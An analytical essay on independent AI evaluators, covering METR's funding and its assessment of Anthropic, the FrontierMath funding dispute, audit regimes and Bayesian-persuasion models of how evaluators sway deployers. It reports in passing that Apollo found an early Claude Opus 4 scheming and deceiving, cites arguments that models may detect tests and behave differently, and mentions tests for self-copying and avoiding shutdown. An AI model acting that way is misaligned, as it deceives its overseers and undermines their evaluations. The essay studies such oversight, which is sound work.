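The best-known evaluators are in a much stronger financial position than Gujarat's auditors were. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if any one company stopped cooperating. The British government funds AISI.

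However, METR uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies. It also needs their permission to see anything confidential, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator may fear losing access more than losing a fee, because without access it has nothing to report.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's list of evaluators includes the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on this income, but it has an interest in customers trusting Claude.

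The best-known dispute over funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI presented in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

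In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

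Critics suspected that the answers had helped o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. That result does not prove OpenAI cheated, because Epoch used a newer set of problems and the public o3 differed from the model OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better set-up around the model.

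Good benchmarks are expensive, and a developer that pays for one does not necessarily distort it. The secrecy did more harm than the payment, because most readers in December did not know that the developer had paid for the test and had the answers, and so could not discount the score. The hidden solutions were a real remedy, because a model that had memorised answers would do worse on those problems than on the rest.

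### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually deep access when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but readers could check very little of the assessment, even by the standards of such work. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to review its data and interview its staff.

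Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and Anthropic's internal use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

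METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the analysis included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

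An evaluator with a strong preference could have used this freedom to report either "almost no change" or "nearly three times as fast". A binding protocol would have fixed the analysis before anyone saw the scores. METR instead published the range, which is a reasonable substitute because readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of analysis. But its conclusion also drew on evidence it could not publish. Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous, so another group with the same data might well have reported a different number.

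METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to say where its findings depended significantly on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

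Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions matter to investors, governments and customers, who have to decide how far to trust Anthropic. They did not affect Anthropic's own decisions, because it already had the evidence. The redactions are only weak evidence of bad news, since Anthropic had a plausible reason to hide good and bad news alike. People may also infer too little from silence. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which receivers were not sceptical enough of senders who disclosed nothing.

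METR's access did make one discrepancy public. In its public August report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

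The public statement that Anthropic was below the threshold was defensible, but it omitted how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on its expectations of future models and overall progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

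METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in more than seven months. An accurate report can therefore arrive too late to influence the decision it is about.

### Stricter audits and legal duties

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, defines four assurance levels. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems, with limited access to confidential information. The second gives auditors more access, also covers the company's wider practices and relies less on what the company says. The highest involves continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and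 the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top levels depend on methods that do not exist yet.

These levels mainly describe how hard it would be for a developer to fool its auditor. The persuasion model concerns a separate risk, that the auditor or anyone who edits its report could mislead the reader. METR's work at Anthropic went well beyond a short test of one system, but the redactions hid many of its findings from the public, and better access would not have solved that. An auditor's promise to follow its protocol would be more credible if the auditor registered its analysis in advance and a second auditor could examine the full evidence.

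European rules come closest to making outside evaluation a duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

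Signatories also have to give the EU's AI Office any available reports from their outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and explain why they chose those evaluators. Signatories that used no outside evaluator have to justify not using one. The reports therefore go to a body with legal powers, because the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models since August 2026. But the company still picks the evaluator and negotiates the terms.

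California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is weaker. Large frontier developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none need only say so. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, also relies on disclosure.

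None of these laws contains the Gujarat reforms, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had someone repeat a sample of the tests. The laws also do not require an evaluator to publish its protocol before testing starts. They mainly make it harder for a company to hide that it used no outside evaluator, or that it removed something from its own published documents.

### Whether a report has changed a release

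Reports from outside evaluators have led developers to fix models, as SecureBio's report did before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already public.

The clearest advice against a release came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo may have influenced the decision, but the version it tested was unfinished, and Anthropic would presumably have kept training the model anyway.

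METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a more limited effect. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence from after the release also indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both the original and updated reviews so that readers could see what had changed. By then, the model had been in use for about three months.

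The public record therefore contains repairs, a corrected argument and one warning about an unfinished model, but no finished model that a developer demonstrably held back because of an outside report. There may be undisclosed cases, since a company that drops a model after a bad result has little reason to announce it. In November, soon after METR's assessment, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower progress on 12 September, while METR was still collecting its data.

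## Do evaluator and deployer start from the same beliefs?

The evaluator in Case B can keep its promise perfectly and still lose all its influence if it misjudges what the deployer believed before the report. Its protocol flags every unsafe model and 4/9 of the safe ones, which takes a deployer that starts at 0.1 to exactly the deployment threshold of 0.2. The same flag takes a deployer that starts at 0.05 only to

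0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 4/9) ≈ 0.106,

so this deployer releases the model anyway. To make it obey, the evaluator has to cut the share of safe models it flags from 4/9 to 4/19, or about 21%.

The table shows the result for several deployers. The evaluator's prior is 0.1 throughout, and the evaluator uses it to calculate how many models it expects the deployer to hold back.

| Deployer's prior | Risk after a flag, original protocol | Held back, original protocol | Held back, protocol redesigned for this deployer |
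| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.28 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.099 | 0.198 | 0% | 49.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.106 | 0% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0% | 14% |

If the deployer is more worried than the evaluator assumed, the evaluator only misses a chance to flag more models, but if the deployer is even slightly less worried, the original protocol achieves nothing. In Case A, these effects are reversed. A deployer that starts at 0.35 instead of 0.3 is at 0.24 after a "clear", so it holds back every model.

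*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) proves that this pattern is general. With a fixed protocol, the sender's payoff can jump when the receiver's prior changes slightly. If the sender knows the new prior and can redesign the protocol, its payoff changes only gradually.

They also study a sender that is bound to its protocol but free to choose the words around it. In their model, the wording shifts the receiver's prior, not necessarily rationally. A worrying introduction that moved the Case B deployer's prior from 0.05 to 0.1 would make the original flag effective again, and commitment to the protocol would not prevent this. Their experiments used language models to simulate the audience, so they provide little evidence of how much wording would influence a real safety committee.

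### The dispute over common priors

Most of economics and game theory assumes that people start with the same prior and disagree only because they have seen different things. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 how strong this assumption is. If two people share a prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) surveys the many results that followed.

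Suppose the evaluator announces a risk of 0.3 and the deployer announces 0.1. If they share a prior, the gap can only come from different information, so the evaluator should suspect that the deployer has reassuring evidence, and the deployer should suspect that the evaluator has alarming evidence. They revise their numbers, announce them again and repeat this until the numbers match.

People who seem rational often disagree in public and keep disagreeing. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) considers this perhaps the most compelling argument against assuming that people share the same prior beliefs. He also asks why economists have been so unwilling to accept that people have their own probabilities when they already accept that people have their own preferences.

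*Why Common Priors* (Hanson, 2001) defends the common-prior assumption. It argues that two Bayesians must have the same prior if they think the process that gave them their priors was just as likely to have swapped them. An evaluator that admits it would have the deployer's prior if it had developed in a product team therefore needs a reason to trust its own prior more.

But this requires the two sides to agree about where their beliefs came from, which may be as contentious as the beliefs themselves. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, note that Bayes' rule specifies how to process new information but gives little guidance on choosing a prior. They mention a lack of experiments or historical records as one reason for open disagreement. This fits catastrophic risks from AI, since nobody has a long record of past models with known outcomes to estimate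 a base rate from.

### How one report moves two different priors

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* stresses that giving up the common prior does not mean that "anything can happen". In Alonso and Câmara's persuasion model, the two sides' posteriors remain linked even when their priors differ. They assume that the two sides know each other's priors, that neither rules out any state, and that both agree on how likely each report is in each state. Anyone who knows the evaluator's posterior can then calculate the deployer's, without knowing which protocol produced it.

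With two states, the rule is easiest to write in odds:

deployer's odds after the report = evaluator's odds after the report × (deployer's prior odds / evaluator's prior odds)

In Case B, the evaluator's prior odds of "unsafe" are 1 to 9, and a deployer with a prior of 0.05 has odds of 1 to 19, so the last factor is 9/19. After the original flag, the evaluator's odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 9/19 gives the deployer's odds of 9 to 76, which correspond to the probability of 0.106 calculated above.

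The evaluator can use the rule in reverse to design its protocol. The deployer's belief reaches 0.2 when the evaluator's reaches about 0.345, so on the evaluator's graph, the step at which the deployer starts to hold back moves from 0.2 to 0.345. The stretched string then has a height of 0.1/0.345, or about 0.29, at the evaluator's prior of 0.1. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works, and Alonso and Câmara point out that disagreement gives the evaluator no additional ways to persuade.

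This also means that an evaluator that sees only the deployer's decisions cannot tell whether the deployer thinks the danger is unlikely or just minds it less. For example, a deployer with a prior of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.2 reacts to every report exactly as one with a prior of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.345 would.

If the evaluator and deployer share a prior, listening to the evaluator never makes a rational deployer worse off. If their priors differ, this is guaranteed only according to the deployer's own beliefs. Suppose that in Case A the true share of unsafe models is 0.3, as the evaluator believes, but the deployer thinks it is 0.25. The evaluator can then clear all the safe models and three quarters of the unsafe ones, and the deployer will expect to break even by releasing them. Out of 1,000 models, it actually releases 700 safe and 225 unsafe ones, for an average loss of 0.2 across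 all 1,000. Without a report, it would have released nothing and lost nothing. The release rate is 92.5%, compared with a maximum of 87.5% under a common prior.

### Disagreement as a reason to test

An evaluator with exactly the same payoffs as the deployer may still be eager to test because it thinks the deployer's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the evaluator puts the risk at 0.3 and the deployer puts it at 0.1, so the deployer releases every model by default. The evaluator expects this policy to yield an average payoff of −0.5 per model and a perfect test to raise that to 0.7. The deployer expects the same test to raise the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.9. Both want the test, but the evaluator values it three times as much because it expects the results to support its higher estimate of the risk.

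Economists had noticed this motive before. Alonso and Câmara found, more surprisingly, that a sender can gain from testing even if the receiver already favours the sender's cause more than the sender thinks the facts justify.

In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's value is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects.

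| Value of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat expects the value to be 1.7, while the politician privately expects 1.1. She expects that a pilot study revealing the exact value would cut his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can instead commission a study that shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the value must be 1 or 2. He thinks 2 is far more likely, so he raises his effort to 1.83. He gives this second result a probability of 0.6, but she gives it 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8.

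The politician gains because the two disagree about how likely each result is, even though they agree on what each result means. With a common prior, no study could raise his average effort. Alonso and Câmara prove that for almost every pair of priors, the sender gains from some test if there are at least three states and the receiver's action varies smoothly with the value it expects. Cases A and B have two states and a threshold, so the theorem does not cover them. A deployer that adjusts the strictness of its safeguards to the severity of the danger comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

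They suggest that this could explain why industry-funded studies so often favour the industry, which Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example did not predict. In their own smooth model without a common prior, the best study often reveals only part of the truth, and the sponsor is more optimistic than its audience about the good results.

Alonso and Câmara also describe US police trials of body cameras in which every officer could watch the footage before writing a report. Critics thought this would influence the reports. The designers could have had some officers write their reports before watching, at no extra cost, and Alonso and Câmara believe the designers deliberately chose not to.

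A deployer should not take a one-sided choice of tests as proof of bad faith. An evaluator that sincerely believes models are dangerous, or that they are safe, will prefer tests that it expects to support that belief.

### Designing for a deployer whose prior is unknown

Often the evaluator does not know the deployer's prior. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) considers a sender that knows only a set of priors the receiver might have and guards against the worst of them. With two states, the same prior is worst under every protocol, which makes the problem simple. If the Case B deployer's prior could be anything from 0.05 to 0.1, the evaluator designs for 0.05, flags 4/19 of the safe models and expects the deployer to hold back 29% of all models. Designing for 0.1 would raise the expected share to 50% if the prior is 0.1, but the deployer would hold back no models if its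 prior is lower. If 0.05 and 0.1 were the only possibilities, the evaluator would need to be at least 58% sure that the prior is 0.1 to prefer designing for it.

The evaluator's caution raises the average payoff of a deployer whose prior really is 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.71, because the evaluator has designed a flag strong enough to persuade a more sceptical deployer. In general, Kosterina finds that the receiver strictly prefers a sender that does not know the receiver's prior. A deployer therefore has a reason to keep its risk estimate private, much as it does with its threshold.

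With three or more states, the worst prior depends on the protocol. In Kosterina's example, the state is 0, 1 or 2, and the receiver approves only if it expects at least 1.6. The receiver may believe that 1 and 2 are equally likely, or that 0 and 2 are. If the sender always recommended approval in states 1 and 2 and never in state 0, a receiver with the first belief would expect 1.5 and refuse. The sender instead recommends approval always in state 2, two thirds of the time in state 1 and a quarter of the time in state 0. A receiver with either belief then expects exactly 1.6 when the sender recommends approval.

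A sender that knew and shared the receiver's prior would never recommend approval in the worst states, but one that does not know the prior may recommend approval some of the time in all of them. In the courtroom version, the judge sometimes convicts completely innocent defendants. Likewise, an approval-leaning evaluator that was unsure of the deployer's prior might clear a few of the most dangerous models. Kosterina shows that making the sender more ignorant can hurt both sides, so a deployer can be worse off for keeping its prior secret.

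Guarding against the worst case can be too pessimistic. Parakhonyak and Sobolev instead have the sender minimise its largest possible regret, which is the gap between what it gets and what it could have got had it known the receiver's prior. If the Case B deployer's prior is either 0.05 or 0.1, the evaluator can do this with two kinds of flag. A strong flag covers 58% of the unsafe models and 12% of the safe ones, and either deployer obeys it. A weak flag covers the rest of the unsafe models and another 19% of the safe ones, and only the more worried deployer obeys it. The less worried deployer then holds back 17% of models and the more worried one 38%, each 12 percentage points below the best possible.

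In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the sender learns from the past decisions of people with the same preferences as the receiver. The sender considers every prior that could explain those decisions and plans for the worst of them. A record of releases may not rule out many priors, because a deployer that releases models without any report reveals only that its prior is below 0.2.

### Leaving some slack

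An evaluator can guard against small errors about the prior while giving up little influence. The proof in *Sequential Information Design* (2022) uses the best protocol most of the time and full disclosure the rest of the time. If the Case B evaluator runs a perfect test on 11% of models and its usual protocol on the others, any deployer with a prior of at least 0.09 will hold back a flagged model. The share of models held back falls only from 50% to about 46%.

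*Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) proves that the loss from such a safety margin is at most proportional to the size of the error it covers. The paper studies an online platform that recommends new content and, like its users, does not know how good the content tends to be. The platform starts with a wide margin and narrows it as it observes more items. An AI evaluator could rarely do this, because it would need to find out which past models were actually unsafe.

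Their limit on the loss is much weaker when one of the states is very rare. Suppose an unsafe release harms the deployer 99 times as much as a safe one benefits it. If both sides think that one model in 200 is unsafe, the caution-leaning evaluator can, as before, get half of all models held back. If the deployer instead thinks that one in 400 is unsafe, the evaluator can get only a quarter held back, and a protocol designed for one in 200 would get none held back. The two priors differ by a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little for any data on past AI models to show which is right.

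Slack also protects against uncertainty about what the deployer wants. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, show that in almost all problems with finitely many states and actions, a sender that is slightly unsure of the receiver's payoffs can still get close to its commitment payoff. The exceptions are the problems where it matters how the receiver breaks ties.

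The sender has to give up more to protect against unknown outside information. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) models a sender and receiver who share a prior, but the sender does not know what else the receiver might learn. The sender first keeps only the protocols with the best worst-case payoff. From these, it picks the one that does best if its guess about the receiver's other information is right.

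In their example, a prosecutor faces a defendant who is innocent with probability 1/2 and otherwise equally likely to have committed a misdemeanour or a felony. The judge convicts if the defendant is at least 2/3 likely to be guilty, and gives the maximum sentence if a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanour. The standard solution exonerates only half of the innocent defendants, which leaves everyone else exactly 2/3 likely to be guilty. A hostile witness can defeat this by occasionally identifying a felon. The remaining defendants are then slightly less than 2/3 likely to be guilty, so the judge acquits them all. The robust solution exonerates every innocent defendant but does not reveal which of the guilty are felons.

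Case A is just as fragile. If another source proves that just one of the 700 safe models the evaluator clears is safe, the risk for each of the other 874 cleared models rises just above 0.2, and the deployer holds them all back. By Dworczak and Pavan's standard, an evaluator that fears every possible outside source should use a perfect test in both Case A and Case B, which is what the deployer wants.

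### Disagreement about the test

This analysis assumes that both sides agree on what the test measures, which Alonso and Câmara call a "commonly understood experiment". The two sides may disagree about how likely a model is to be unsafe, but they agree on how often an unsafe model would pass. In AI evaluation, that pass rate is often harder to determine than the likelihood that the model is unsafe.

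Suppose the Case A evaluator offers a test that it considers perfect. The deployer agrees that every safe model passes, but thinks that an unsafe one passes with probability *m*. After a pass, the risk is

0.3 × *m* / (0.7 + 0.3 × *m*),

which exceeds 0.2 if *m* is above 7/12. A pass then no longer justifies release, however honest the evaluator is. This is the same 7/12 that the approval-leaning evaluator uses up on purpose in its best protocol, so that protocol leaves no room for accidental misses. If just 5% of the unsafe models it means to flag slip through, the risk after a "clear" is 0.206 and the deployer holds back everything.

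A deployer that is unsure whether a test works can use its average estimate of *m*. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the test is perfect and a 50% chance that it is worthless, meaning every model passes, *m* is 0.5, and the deployer releases a model that passes. If it thinks the test is 60% likely to be worthless, it doesn't release the model. Running the same test again won't help, because a model that passed a worthless test once will pass it every time.

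If the evaluator and deployer disagree about how the test works, the same report can also move their beliefs in opposite directions. This can't happen when they agree about the test and there are only two states, even if their priors differ. A deployer might suspect that dangerous models always pass, because they hide what they can do, while one safe model in ten fails by accident. A pass then raises the deployer's estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 0.3 to 0.32, although the evaluator takes it as proof of safety.

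*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test provides little evidence of how a model will behave in deployment if the model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulation to require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts to review the justifications. For existing models, they name three assumptions:

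- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

If any of these assumptions is false, an unsafe model can pass, so *m* depends on all three. If each holds 90% of the time for an unsafe model, independently of the others, then all three hold 73% of the time, and *m* could be as high as 27%. The deployer can accept that in Case A. But if the harm from an unsafe release is 99 times the benefit of a safe one, the deployer can tolerate an *m* of only about 2.4%, and each assumption has to hold about 99.2% of the time.

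If the evaluator states its assumptions instead of reporting only a "pass", the deployer can substitute its own numbers, and both can see where they disagree. If they disagree about whether the test tasks resemble the real danger, they can design a better task, but arguing about the prior would not resolve that disagreement.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, whose methods experts can try to anticipate. They see no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that humans would miss. They conclude that development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. This conclusion is stronger than the argument about *m* supports, since a deployer with moderate losses can sensibly act on an imperfect test, but there is little reason not to write the assumptions down.

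### How far apart informed people are

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, measured some of these disagreements. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. They spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median probability fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

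The two groups' final estimates differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. If both groups agreed on what a test showed, a result that raised the median sceptic to 20% would raise the median worried participant to 98%. Even a test that caught every real danger would need a false-alarm rate below 0.5% to have this effect. These forecasts cover the whole century, not the release of one model, so they illustrate the size of the gap but are not priors for Case A or Case B.

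The institute also asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, avoid being shut down and do similarly dangerous things. The sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would affect them. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years went by without one. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

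The groups also tended to care about different evidence. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were about whether researchers could align AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were more about lethal technologies and AI systems that had tried to gain power. The same evaluation might therefore persuade one group but not the other.

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their views differ more than those of informed people in general. Its earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, found a smaller but still large gap. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

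On a narrower question, respondents said a test result would change their estimates a great deal. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but tests run with SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

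These statements are about how people would react, and people may react less to a real result. Still, the statements suggest that an evaluator can have more influence with a specific test whose meaning the experts accept than with an overall verdict on AI risk.

None of these studies compares an evaluator with the deployer it reports to. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest, and in them METR and Anthropic differed more over the quality of the evidence than over the size of the risk.
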